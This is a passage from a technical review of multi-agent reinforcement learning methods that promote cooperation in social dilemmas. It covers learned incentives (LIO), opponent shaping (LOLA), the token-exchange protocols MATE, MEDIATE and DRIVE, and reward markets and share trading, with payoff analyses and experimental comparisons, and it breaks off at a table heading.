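The LIO agents divided the work. One cleaned the river, and the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than ordinary agents with give-reward actions or agents with a built-in aversion to inequality. Their total approached that of a centrally trained pair that maximized the joint reward. The ordinary agents learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

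Yang and colleagues tested which behavior the harvester rewarded by pairing saved copies of it with three scripted agents. One cleaned the river successfully, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved around the river without cleaning. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes of training, the harvester gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses as well.

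Yang and colleagues think the harvester had forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed. This is consistent with how the gradient works, since an action the co-player never takes doesn't affect the co-player's updates and so gives the harvester no signal about the action's worth. In Escape Room, where agents kept exploring at a higher rate, the incentives stayed accurate.

The harvester also had some help. Its incentive function received a direct signal of which agents had used their cleaning beams, so it did not have to discover from the images which actions might be worth paying for. (The ordinary agents that could choose how much to give had the same signal.)

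### Shaping a co-player through actions

LIO is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent chooses its behaviour or incentives to influence a co-player's next learning update. The idea began with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues proposed to remedy mutual defection between naive learners.

A naive learner tries to improve V¹(θ¹, θ²), its return given both agents' current parameters. A LOLA agent tries to improve V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the update it expects a naive co-player to make next. It therefore updates in the direction:

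∇₁V¹ + β(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

The subscripts show whose parameters each derivative is taken with respect to, and β is the co-player's learning rate. The added term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1's policy can influence that change.

In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA's added term is zero. The co-player loses 1 by cooperating whatever the LOLA agent does, so the LOLA agent's policy cannot affect the direction of the co-player's update. LOLA needs repeated play and memory, which let an agent answer defection with defection and so make cooperation the better choice for a learning co-player. LIO has the same kind of term, with the incentive parameters η in place of the policy. Because η changes the co-player's reward directly, LIO can influence a co-player even where LOLA cannot.

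LOLA does well when the game is repeated. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and earned −1.06 per round on average, compared with −1.98 for naive learners. When the agents estimated the gradients from play, the figures were 66% and −1.17. An agent also had a selfish reason to adopt LOLA, because against a naive learner it earned −1.28 with LOLA and −1.99 without.

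One weakness of the formula is that it accounts for how agent 1's policy affects agent 2's update, but not for how that policy affects agent 1's gain from the update. Foerster and colleagues dropped this second effect to concentrate on shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores it as part of a more stable method. According to that paper, LOLA fails because agents act on the assumption that the opponent will respond. *COLA* (2022) identifies a related inconsistency, which is that a LOLA agent wrongly assumes its co-player is naive when both use LOLA.

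LIO has no missing term, because an agent's incentives go only to others and do not directly enter its own environment reward. It also waits for the recipients to update instead of predicting what they will do. But it removes only part of the inconsistency. A LIO agent's policy learns by ordinary policy gradient, as its co-players assume, but its incentive function also changes, and its co-players do not account for this. A LIO agent therefore cannot learn to reward a co-player in order to be rewarded in return.

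Yang and colleagues also gave LOLA agents a give-reward action in Escape Room. These agents found the solution inconsistently. In a version where one agent could only pull the lever and learned by ordinary policy gradient, a LOLA partner got it to cooperate in only two of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute LIO's more stable results to the second episode and to keeping incentives separate from actions.

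### What the giver has to know

In its basic form, LIO has direct access to its co-players' parameters. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that independent agents would not normally have this access. To avoid relying on it, Yang and colleagues tested a decentralized version. After each episode, the agent fits a model of its co-player's policy by finding the parameters that make the observed actions most likely. It then simulates the co-player's update on this model and differentiates through the simulation. The decentralized agents solved both the two-player and three-player Escape Room but learned more slowly.

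Escape Room has only three positions and three moves, so modelling a co-player is easy. Results from LOLA suggest it may be harder in a larger game. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters in the Coin game, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to model each other, compared with roughly 50% for picking up coins indiscriminately.

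The decentralized agent still needs to know what its co-player observes, what rewards the co-player gets, and that the co-player learns by policy gradient. Yang and colleagues argue that these conditions hold wherever incentives are feasible, because nobody can give incentives rationally without such information. This seems too strong, because an agent can see that the river is cleaner and reward the cleaner without knowing what the cleaner observed or how much cleaning reduced its own reward.

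Needing to know the co-player's rewards may be a less serious problem than it seems, because the co-player's environment reward does not depend on η and so drops out of the formula for ∂θ̂ʲ/∂η. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the giver gains 2β per unit of η_C whether cooperating reduces the co-player's reward by 1 or 10. However, the giver does not learn from this how large the incentive must be before the co-player changes direction.

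A co-player's own rewards matter more when the agent giving incentives looks more than one update ahead, because they determine where the co-player ends up. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) studies a leader that changes the environment of a follower whose reward the leader cannot see. The leader estimates the reward from the follower's behaviour after each change, then differentiates through the estimate. The paper also bounds the error in the leader's gradient that results from an error in the estimated reward.

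LIO also assumes that incentives are never negative and never exceed 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma or 2 in the other two games. Yang and colleagues chose these maximums so that an incentive could outweigh any penalty or lost opportunity from cooperating. LIO therefore shares the sensitivity to reward scale that Altmann and colleagues criticize.

Ruling out negative incentives also excludes penalties, which may take less from the giver's own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the giver loses αq per unit of reward for cooperation, so it loses more as cooperation spreads. If the same rate applied to penalties, the giver would lose α(1 − q) per unit of penalty for defection, which falls to zero when everyone cooperates.

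Finally, recipients cannot refuse an incentive, because whatever a LIO agent gives goes straight into their training signal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it judged the giver. Outside a simulation, the agents would also need something of value to give. In comments that NeurIPS (2020) published alongside the paper, one reviewer asked what the currency of reward might be in the real world.

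LIO also requires someone to deploy agents that use it. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises this as an objection and instead has a central planner use the same kind of gradient.

### Learning across many episodes

A method can lengthen the episode to include the updates instead of differentiating through them. Yang and colleagues tried a simple version of this in Escape Room. The giver kept its policy fixed while the recipient learned over many episodes. The giver then learned from its own average reward in a set of test episodes. The pair's total reward improved, but much more slowly than with LIO.

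In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) developed this approach into a practical method for shaping through actions. The method treats a long series of games, with the co-player's updates in between, as one episode. The agent's memory covers the whole series, so it can track how the co-player changes. The method doesn't need the co-player's parameters or learning rule, and it avoids the second derivatives that LOLA requires.

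A co-player usually learns from a batch of games at once, which makes it difficult to work out how much a single action changed it. If it plays B games before each update, any one action has only about 1/B of the influence on that update, but the update affects all B games in the next round. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit an action with the remaining reward in its own game, divided by B, plus the reward from all later rounds, averaged over the B games. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current game, and in their tests its agents ended in mutual defection.

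The outcome also depended on which agents trained together. Agents that trained only against naive learners learned to exploit them. Groups made up entirely of learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because no agent visibly learned during a series and so none could discover that its actions influenced others. Mixed groups learned to cooperate, because the naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to shape their co-players, and the learning-aware agents made exploitation unprofitable. Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified two-player Cleanup.

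Their analysis also shows that LOLA agents cooperate if they simulate only a few of the co-player's updates, but if they simulate many, each tries to extort the other and both earn little. This may be a problem for Yang and colleagues' idea of differentiating through several updates, although incentives may not behave in the same way as actions.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes the separation between naive and learning-aware agents. Its agents are sequence models, which can adapt to what they have seen without changing their parameters. Training against varied co-players was enough to teach them to work out, within an episode, how to respond to the one they faced. They then behaved like fast learners that others could shape, and they learned to cooperate without any assumptions about each other's learning rules.

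Other methods replace the derivative with a simpler rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses one called Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025. An action's *advantage* to an agent is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. With two agents, agent i learns from a modified advantage:

A* = Aᵢ + c × (discounted sum of i's past advantages) × Aⱼ

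Here c is a positive constant. Agent i favours actions that are good for j when the game has been going better than expected for i, and actions that are bad for j when it has been going worse. This looks much like tit-for-tat. The method also extends to more than two agents and works with a standard learning algorithm.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) uses a similar product as an extra reward. The agent keeps a running balance of how much a co-player has helped or harmed it, then multiplies that balance by how much its current action helps or harms the co-player. It earns the extra reward for returning help with help and harm with harm. This is meant to influence what the co-player learns.

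An agent can also influence co-players that are not learning, if they respond to its reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents meet in pairs, one decides how much to donate, and the recipient then publicly rates the donor. A donation affects the donor's rating, which affects how much future partners give. Their agent fits models of the others' policies from public observations and differentiates through this chain. In an established population that followed fixed rules, it reached 99% of the reward from full cooperation, while standard algorithms learned to act the same way toward every partner. The experiment tested a single learner joining an established population, so it does not show that such a population would form.

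None of these later methods shows whether an agent would still pay to influence a co-player if it bore the full cost. Kolumbus (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, studies this question using game theory. In the model, people use learning agents to play repeated games for them and can have those agents pay each other, at the payer's own expense, to influence how the others learn. Under fairly general conditions, a situation where nobody pays is unstable because some player can gain by starting to pay. In a broad class of games, the payments leave every player better off. In auctions, they lead the bidders to collude, which leaves the auctioneer with little or no revenue.

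## What do fixed rules for exchanging rewards achieve?

Under a fixed protocol, agents, unlike LIO agents, do not have to learn what to give. They only learn how to play the game, from rewards that the designer's rule has already adjusted. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such rule, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE).

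### How MATE works

A token in MATE is a fixed amount of reward, x, the same for all agents. Agents exchange tokens with their neighbours, who are all the other agents in the Coin game and the agents within view in Harvest.

Each agent judges a step by comparing what happened with what it expected:

TD(r) = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is a reward and V is the agent's learned estimate of its return from a given situation. The temporal difference (TD) is zero or more when the step went at least as well as the agent expected.

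After every step, the agents do the following:

1. *Request.* Each agent calculates TD from its environment reward. If the result is at least zero, it sends a token to every neighbour, as a kind of thanks.
2. *Response.* An agent that receives a token adds x to its own reward and calculates TD again. If the result is at least zero, it replies with x. If the step is still worse than it expected, it replies with −x.
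3. *Adjustment.* Each agent learns from its environment reward, plus the largest request it received, plus the smallest reply it received. If it received nothing, it adds nothing.

Because only the smallest reply counts, one dissatisfied neighbour can turn a reward into a penalty, however many others are content. Phan and colleagues chose this over a sum so that replies from a majority could not outweigh the reply of an agent that was being exploited. This choice also keeps the adjustment between −x and 2x. Senders do not lose what they send, so the tokens create new reward instead of transferring existing reward.

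### How large the token must be

Altmann and colleagues work out how MATE changes the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + 2x, R + 2x | S + x, T − x |
| **Defect** | T − x, S + x | P, P |

If both agents cooperate, each sends the other a token as a request and accepts the one it receives, so both gain two tokens. If only one defects, the defector does better than it expected and sends a token. The cooperator keeps this token but is still worse off than it expected, so it replies with −x and sends no request of its own.

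Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when R + 2x ≥ T − x, or x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, it is at least as good when S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. The token must therefore satisfy:

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

Greed is divided by three because a player that switches from cooperating to defecting gives up two tokens and pays a third.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix used earlier, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is 1/3, so the token must be at least 1. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the token must be at least 10. With a token of only 1 in the scaled game, a player facing a cooperator gets −8 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so the dilemma returns. Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the threshold.

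The entry for mutual defection is less certain than the others because it assumes that two defectors exchange no tokens. An agent that expects P and receives P has a TD of zero, so it passes the test in step 1. Two settled defectors could therefore exchange tokens too. If they did so at every step, each would get P + 2x, which is more than the S + x for cooperating alone. Mutual defection would then be an equilibrium whatever the size of the token, alongside mutual cooperation.

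### MATE in the three games

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with a token of 1 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the Coin game with two or four agents, and in Harvest with six or twelve. They ran each setting 20 times.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE agents cooperated about as well as LIO agents, while ordinary learners and agents with a gifting action ended in mutual defection. In both versions of the Coin game, MATE agents earned the most in total and picked up the highest share of coins in their own colour. (The LIO results with two agents suggest that one of them took most of the coins and rewarded the other for keeping away.)

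In Harvest with six agents, MATE, LIO, gifting and ordinary learning did about equally well. With twelve agents, MATE maintained its performance, while the other methods improved at first and then declined as the agents tagged each other more.

These results depend heavily on how the agents judge a step. Phan and colleagues also tested a version where each agent compared its reward with the average of its earlier rewards instead of using V. This version ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and did worse in 12-agent Harvest than any other learning method. The payoff matrix above is the same for both versions, so it cannot explain why only one led to cooperation.

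The researchers then made communication unreliable by letting each of four steps fail with the same probability: sending a request, receiving it, sending the reply and receiving the reply. At a failure rate of 40%, all four steps succeed only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Harvest agents cooperated as well as before at this rate, but did much worse at 80%. In the 4-agent Coin game, cooperation fell even at 10%, though it stayed above that of ordinary learners throughout. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to Harvest's local communication, which keeps a failure from affecting the whole group.

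The size of the token mattered more. Of the values tested in the 4-agent Coin game (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4), only 1 worked well. With any other value, the agents earned less in total than agents moving at random. Smaller tokens left the agents close to ordinary learners. With larger tokens, a single agent often used its tokens to get the others to move away, then collected the coins alone.

Agents in Harvest did well with any token value from 0.5 to 2. At a value of 4, agents in view of each other could earn more by exchanging tokens than by picking apples, so many stopped picking.

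### Agreeing on a token

A designer who doesn't know the scale of the rewards cannot choose a suitable token in advance. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2025) extends MATE so that the agents work out a token during training.

The first experiments compared token values in the Coin game with two, four and six agents. A token of 1 worked reasonably well in all three, but 1.5 was better in the larger groups, where the range of workable values was also narrower. In a two-agent version with much smaller rewards, a token of 1 failed. The best value therefore depends on the number of agents as well as the payoffs, and the two-player formula doesn't include the number of agents.

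The tokens also had to be equal for the agents to cooperate well. Agents cooperated well when both used a token of 1 or both used 2, but less when one used 1 and the other used 2, and cooperation fell further as the gap widened. An agent with a larger token has more influence over its partner than its partner has over it.

MEDIATE therefore has two parts. In the first, each agent adjusts its own token after every ten episodes, starting from 0.1:

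change in token = 0.1 × (relative change in the agent's value estimate) × (size of the lowest reward it has seen)

To estimate value, the agent averages V over each episode and takes the median of the ten averages. If the lowest reward so far is −2 and the estimate rises by 10%, the token grows by 0.02. The lowest reward is in the game's own units, so adjustments are larger in games with larger rewards. The token cannot fall below zero.

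In the second part, the agents average their tokens without revealing them, using a technique called additive secret sharing. Suppose three agents have tokens of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. The first splits 0.6 into three random pieces, say 0.2, 0.7 and −0.3, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each agent then announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 3, so everyone arrives at a token of 1, but nobody has seen anyone else's number. (With only two agents this hides nothing, because each can work out the other's token from the average.)

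The method has two versions. In the synchronized version, each agent starts its next adjustment from the agreed token, and in the isolated version it starts from its own token. The table gives the final results over eight runs. The Coin columns show the percentage of collected coins that matched the collector's colour, which would be 50% with two agents and 17% with six if they collected indiscriminately.

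| Method | Coin, two agents, small rewards (%) | Coin, six agents (%) | Harvest, six agents (total reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 50 ± 1 | 16 ± 1 | 1220 ± 25 |
| LIO | 69 ± 10 | 17 ± 11 | 1192 ± 20 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 69 ± 1 | 39 ± 3 | 1177 ± 20 |
| Own tokens, no agreement | 86 ± 8 | 18 ± 9 | 1204 ± 35 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 97 ± 2 | 41 ± 16 | 1232 ± 17 |
| MEDIATE, synchronized | 93 ± 8 | 50 ± 16 | 1212 ± 20 |

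MEDIATE clearly did better than MATE when rewards were small, the problem it was designed to solve. In the Coin game with six agents, most of the improvement came from agents agreeing on a token. Agents that only adjusted their tokens separately did hardly better than chance, while those that also agreed on one did about as well as MATE or somewhat better. The margins of error are too wide for a more precise comparison.

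The Harvest results give little support to any of the protocols. MATE did worse than ordinary learning, and the better version of MEDIATE only matched the 1230 to 1232 earned by agents with a gifting action. Phan and colleagues had already found that six agents manage Harvest without much help, so the 12-agent version would have been more informative.

Altmann, Winter and colleagues say they have not yet tested MEDIATE with unreliable connections or with agents that defect from the protocol. An agent that entered an inflated token would raise the average for everyone, and the secret sharing would hide which agent did it.

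### Exchanging differences instead of tokens

The more recent protocol by Altmann and colleagues, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), has no token. When a step goes at least as well as an agent expected, the agent sends its neighbours the reward it received. Each neighbour replies with a difference:

d = (neighbour's average reward so far) − (reward the agent reported)

The average covers the current epoch, the batch of play between two policy updates. The agent adds d to its reward and the neighbour subtracts d from its own. With several neighbours, an agent uses the smallest difference it received and the smallest it calculated.

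Two agents that always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma both average R and report R, so the difference is zero and nothing changes. The same is true of two agents that always defect, with P in place of R.

Now suppose that one agent always defects and the other always cooperates. The defector reports T. The cooperator has been averaging S, so it replies with S − T. The defector is left with T + (S − T) = S, and the cooperator with S − (S − T) = T. They have swapped payoffs, which gives the following matrix with the usual numbers:

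| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now gives an agent 2 more reward than defecting, whatever the co-player does. In general, the gain is R − S against a cooperator and T − P against a defector. Both are positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the designer has no threshold to meet.

The full swap happens only if the agent keeps defecting. When only the defector sends a report, its own reward cancels out and it ends up with its neighbour's average reward. If the pair has cooperated until then, that average is still close to R, so the first defection earns the defector about R, the same as cooperating would have. The penalty grows only as further defections pull the average down. Altmann and colleagues intentionally used the average so that one lucky or unlucky step would not trigger a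 large transfer. They also note that their argument concerns which action earns more reward and does not guarantee that learning agents will learn to choose it.

Rescaling the rewards has no effect on learning because the incentives are calculated from the same rewards as the payoffs. If every reward u becomes cu + b, where c is positive, the constant b cancels out of each difference d. So d becomes cd, and the adjusted reward becomes c times its old value, plus b. For example, multiplying all payoffs by ten raises the advantage of cooperating from 2 to 20. But the agents normalize their returns in each epoch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so their policy updates stay exactly the same.

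Altmann and colleagues explain in a shorter version of the paper that normalization alone is not enough. It makes ordinary learners insensitive to the scale of the rewards, but they still learn to defect. When the token is fixed, normalization does not keep it in proportion to the payoffs.

The proof requires c and b to be the same for all agents in an epoch. It doesn't cover one agent's sensor wearing out while the others keep working, or a sensor that can't register anything above a certain level. Each seems at least as likely in practice as a change that affects all agents equally.

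### Tests with changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO and several other methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin game with two and four agents, and 12-agent Harvest. They ran each setting 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each.

With constant rewards, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE. The two were the best methods in the 2-agent Coin game. DRIVE was slightly more cooperative in the 4-agent version, while MATE was slightly more cooperative in Harvest.

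The researchers then repeated the tests with four ways of changing the rewards during training. The last column of the table shows the smallest token that meets MATE's condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma. MATE used a token of 1 throughout.

| Schedule | Multiplier applied to rewards | Smallest sufficient token |
|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | From 1 to 5 | From 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | From 1 to about 0.02 | From 1 to about 0.02 |
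| Steps | From 10 to 13 | From 10 to 13 |
| Shrinking waves | Starts at 1, falls to zero three times | Between 0 and 1 |

The first three schedules barely affected DRIVE. Under the fourth, its cooperation dipped when the rewards came close to zero, then recovered quickly. There is hardly any dilemma when rewards are that small.

MATE withstood only one combination of schedule and game, the steady increase in Harvest. In all the others it became significantly less cooperative, and in some it did worse than ordinary learning. LIO held up under all four schedules in the 4-agent Coin game but declined significantly in the other games. Its incentives still had a fixed upper limit of 2 in the Coin game and 0.25 in Harvest.

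MATE's failure under decay is surprising, because a token of 1 was above the minimum given by the formula. But the formula sets no maximum. If the token is very large compared with the payoffs, it may compensate an agent for being exploited, so the agent replies with another token instead of a penalty. This would fit what Phan and colleagues saw in the Coin game when the token was too large.

These tests support the claim that DRIVE copes with changes of scale, but they leave out the obvious comparison, MEDIATE, whose agents adjust their tokens as they learn. Overlapping teams centred on LMU Munich developed all three protocols and ran all of the comparisons described here.

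### When agents break the rule

Altmann and colleagues describe DRIVE as completely decentralized. It has no central server, and each agent communicates only with its neighbours. The incentives are less decentralized, because the designer gives every agent the same rule before training, and no agent decides whom to reward or penalize, or by how much. Even in MEDIATE, the agents agree on a token using a formula they did not choose. Altmann and colleagues themselves liken the adjusted payoffs to standard reward design.

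This matters because each agent has to apply its own penalty. In DRIVE, a defector must report its gain, accept the reply and subtract the difference from the reward it learns from. Altmann and colleagues work through what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma when one agent defects, the other cooperates and somebody fails to follow the protocol. With the usual numbers, their results are:

| | Defector gets | Cooperator gets |
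|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rule | −3 | 0 |
| Defector does not report its reward | 0 | −3 |
| Cooperator does not reply | 0 | −3 |
| Neither sends anything | 0 | −3 |

A defector that doesn't report therefore keeps the whole temptation payoff, T. Altmann and colleagues argue that it gains no stable advantage, because it also misses replies that could have raised its reward. This argument is unconvincing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where T is the highest payoff. A truthful neighbour's average can never exceed T, and a reply to a defector that has just earned T can only lower the defector's reward. An agent that could choose both its action and whether to report would do best against a cooperator by defecting and not reporting.

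The protocol has one possible remedy that the paper's table leaves out. An agent that is exploited for long enough may come to expect S, and it would then start sending reports of its own. A defector that sends no reports but still answers them truthfully would have to hand over T − S. But a defector that ignores the rule about sending reports could also ignore the rule about answering them truthfully.

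An agent can also gain by replying falsely. Suppose both agents cooperate and average −1, but one claims an average of −11. The honest agent reports −1, receives a difference of −10 and ends up with −11. If the liar also uses −11 to calculate its own adjustment, it ends up with 9.

An agent uses the smallest reply it receives, so a single false reply can outweigh any number of honest ones. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could lead to unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. Their suggestion that the mechanism still works as long as most replies are truthful doesn't follow from this rule. MATE is less vulnerable because a false reply can subtract at most one token.

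Using the smallest reply does help when neighbours merely fail to answer. In a group of three with one defector, either cooperator can impose the penalty alone. More generally, a defector that reports its reward still faces a penalty if at least one neighbour that it harms replies truthfully. Altmann and colleagues call this graceful degradation, because the incentive to cooperate weakens gradually as more agents drop out. The guarantee doesn't extend to agents that always defect and never report, and Altmann and colleagues concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish such agents. An agent that bases incentives on what it sees others do, as a LIO agent does, would not have this particular weakness.

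Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent departs from MATE by leaving the protocol entirely, sending no requests, or sending requests but ignoring the replies. In the 4-agent Coin game, all three departures reduced cooperation. Leaving entirely reduced it most, though the group still cooperated more than ordinary learners did. In 12-agent Harvest, none of the departures made a noticeable difference.

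These results show that a group can tolerate one agent that breaks the rule, but not whether that agent gained by it, because Phan and colleagues measured the performance of the group as a whole. They also chose in advance which agent would deviate and how, so no agent had the chance to learn that leaving the protocol might increase its own reward.

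## Can agents trade rewards or contract over them?

In a token protocol, the designer sets the terms of exchange before training starts. With markets and contracts, the agents set some of those terms themselves. An agent can sell a single action, sell a share of all its future rewards, or agree to a schedule of payments.

### Buying an action

Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2018), in *Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents buy specific actions from each other. At each step, an agent chooses its own action and can also name one that it wants from a co-player. If the co-player takes the named action in that same step, the environment moves a fixed price p from the buyer's reward to the seller's. Otherwise, nobody pays. With two agents, the first one learns from:

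r₁ = R₁ − pδ₁₂ + pδ₂₁

Here R₁ is agent 1's environment reward, δ₁₂ is 1 if agent 2 did what agent 1 offered to buy (and 0 if not), and δ₂₁ is defined the same way for agent 2's offer.

Schmid and colleagues first tested reward trading in an asymmetric matrix game. Without trading, two agents settled on actions that earned them 0.5 each. Agent 2 could have switched to an action that gave agent 1 a reward of 4, but it would have received nothing itself. If agent 1 transfers 1 unit of reward to agent 2 for switching, agent 1 ends up with 3 and agent 2 with 1, so both get more than 0.5. Over 100 runs, the trading agents' total reward fell for about 1,000 steps and then rose steadily.

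In the Coin game, agents could buy only one action from each other, a step away from the current coin. The price was 1.25, more than the 1 that the seller could earn by taking the coin and less than the 2 that the coin's owner would then lose. Each agent could spend 2.5 per coin, enough for two purchases. Agents' rewards rose only with trading, which also increased the share of coins that went to the agent of the matching colour.

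The number of trades rose sharply in the first 200 episodes of the two-agent game and then slowly declined. Schmid and colleagues suspect that buyers had begun to speculate, withholding offers in the hope that the co-player would step back anyway. The matching rule gives buyers a reason to do this, because the seller acts before it can see the offer. Within a single step, an offer can therefore only reduce the buyer's reward, much like a gift in a one-shot game. It can help the buyer only later, if the seller learns that stepping back tends to be rewarded.

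*Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system* (2022) describes how buyers stop offering payment, sellers deliver the action unpaid, and the sellers then unlearn their cooperation. To prevent this, the paper puts one time step between an offer and its acceptance so that the seller knows what it will get, but this requires more communication.

### Markets for larger groups

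*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) tested the action market alongside a *shareholder market*, in which agents offer to sell shares in their own reward or ask to buy shares in another agent's. When a request matches an offer, the buyer receives a fixed fraction of the seller's reward from then on, whatever either agent does. The shares can be free, because an agent with a lot at stake may benefit from giving others a reason to help it.

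A balance sheet records what each agent owes the others. An agent pays only when it has earned a positive reward, so some debts are still unpaid when the episode ends. *History Matters* handles this differently by keeping money separate from reward. Its agents pay for each other's actions from a balance that cannot fall below zero, and an agent that cannot afford its preferred option must choose a cheaper one.

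Trading also multiplies the actions an agent has to explore. In a group of 16, an agent with five ordinary actions would have more than two trillion combinations to choose from if it could make a separate offer to every co-player at each step. Schmid and colleagues therefore allowed only one offer at a time in the action market. With A ordinary actions and N agents, this gives A + (N − 1)A² choices, or 380 in the example. In the shareholder market, a sale offer goes to everyone and an agent can either buy or sell, which gives 2AN choices, or 160.

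The experiments tested both markets with 4, 8 and 16 agents, with 20 runs per setting. In one game, agents competed for machines that shut down for eight steps after each use, and some agents had more urgent, higher-reward tasks than others. In the other, some agents could either consume a raw resource for a reward of 0.02 or refine it so that a different type of agent could consume it for a reward of 5. In every setting, a group with a market earned the highest total reward. Deep Q-networks handled the extra actions better than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, which did noticeably worse in the action market.

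The size of the payments mattered more in the shareholder market than in the action market. In the shareholder market, larger dividends shifted reward towards agents with less urgent tasks but made the outcome less efficient.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Schmid and colleagues found that only a negative price increased cooperation, and they used −1.9. With that price, an agent making an "offer" takes 1.9 from a co-player that performs the named action, so naming defection fines the co-player for defecting. Pairs of Q-learners consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 steps. But once a co-player cooperates, an agent can collect the same 1.9 by naming cooperation, so the price alone does not explain why the agents learned to cooperate.

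### Shares in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose that each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma holds a share s of its co-player's reward and keeps 1 − s of its own. With the usual numbers, the game becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3 + 3s, −3s |
| **Defect** | −3s, −3 + 3s | −2, −2 |

Before sharing, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. When each player gives the other a share s of its reward, a player who cooperates loses only 1 − s and gains 2s, so it earns 3s − 1 more than by defecting, whatever the co-player does. Both choices are therefore best responses at s = 1/3, and cooperating is better at any larger share. If cooperating lowers the player's own reward by c and raises the co-player's by b, the threshold is c/(b + c).

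At s = 1/2, a lone defector and a lone cooperator both get −1.5. Binding promises of 1.5 produced the same matrix. Unlike a fixed promise, a share scales with the rewards, so s = 1/2 still resolves the dilemma if every payoff is ten times larger.

Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, used this matrix to test whether agents would reach such a deal themselves. Agents that had to split their rewards equally learned to cooperate. When pooling rewards was optional at every step and required both agents to agree, they ended up in mutual defection. An agent could defect, refuse to pool and keep the whole temptation payoff.

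The agents did learn to cooperate when they could trade lasting shares in their rewards, in blocks of either 50% or 10%. Each agent started with all of its own shares, and a trade went through only if both agents wanted it. With 10% blocks, holding about 60% of the co-player's reward, well above the one-third threshold, seemed to be enough to keep agents from defecting. With 50% blocks, learning was slow, and the agents first drifted towards mutual defection.

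The important difference is probably that an agent could not take back the shares it had traded without its co-player's agreement, so a defector still had to hand over part of its gain. Agents that pooled rewards one step at a time made no such commitment. Kölle and colleagues had agents exchange shares one for one, which avoided the need to set a price. They consider finding a fair price one of the hardest parts of building such a market.

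### How much reward has to change hands

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the threshold as a measure of how hard a dilemma is. The measure is the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation is still the better choice whatever the others do. In the matrix above, this share is two thirds. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the share.

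Under their definition of a social dilemma, some level of reward sharing always gives every agent an incentive to cooperate. If each of n agents keeps 1/n of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, every agent receives an equal part of the group's total. Cooperating raises that total by definition, so it also raises each agent's reward.

Agents can sometimes keep more of their reward, and still have no incentive to defect, by choosing whom to share with. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a player earns 1 by defecting or gives 3 to others by cooperating. In the first game, the 3 is split between the other two players, and each agent can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. In the second, all of it goes to the next player in a circle. Agents that share equally with both others can still keep only 3/5, but those that share only with the player whose cooperation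 benefits them can keep 3/4.

Games such as Harvest have no payoff table to calculate from, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold by training agents. They started with one agent and added others until the group was complete. These agents were mostly selfish, and each learned from its own reward. They then raised, in stages, the share of reward that agents gave away, and looked for the point at which the group did about as well as it ever would.

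| Game | Agents | Largest share an agent can keep |
|---|---|---|
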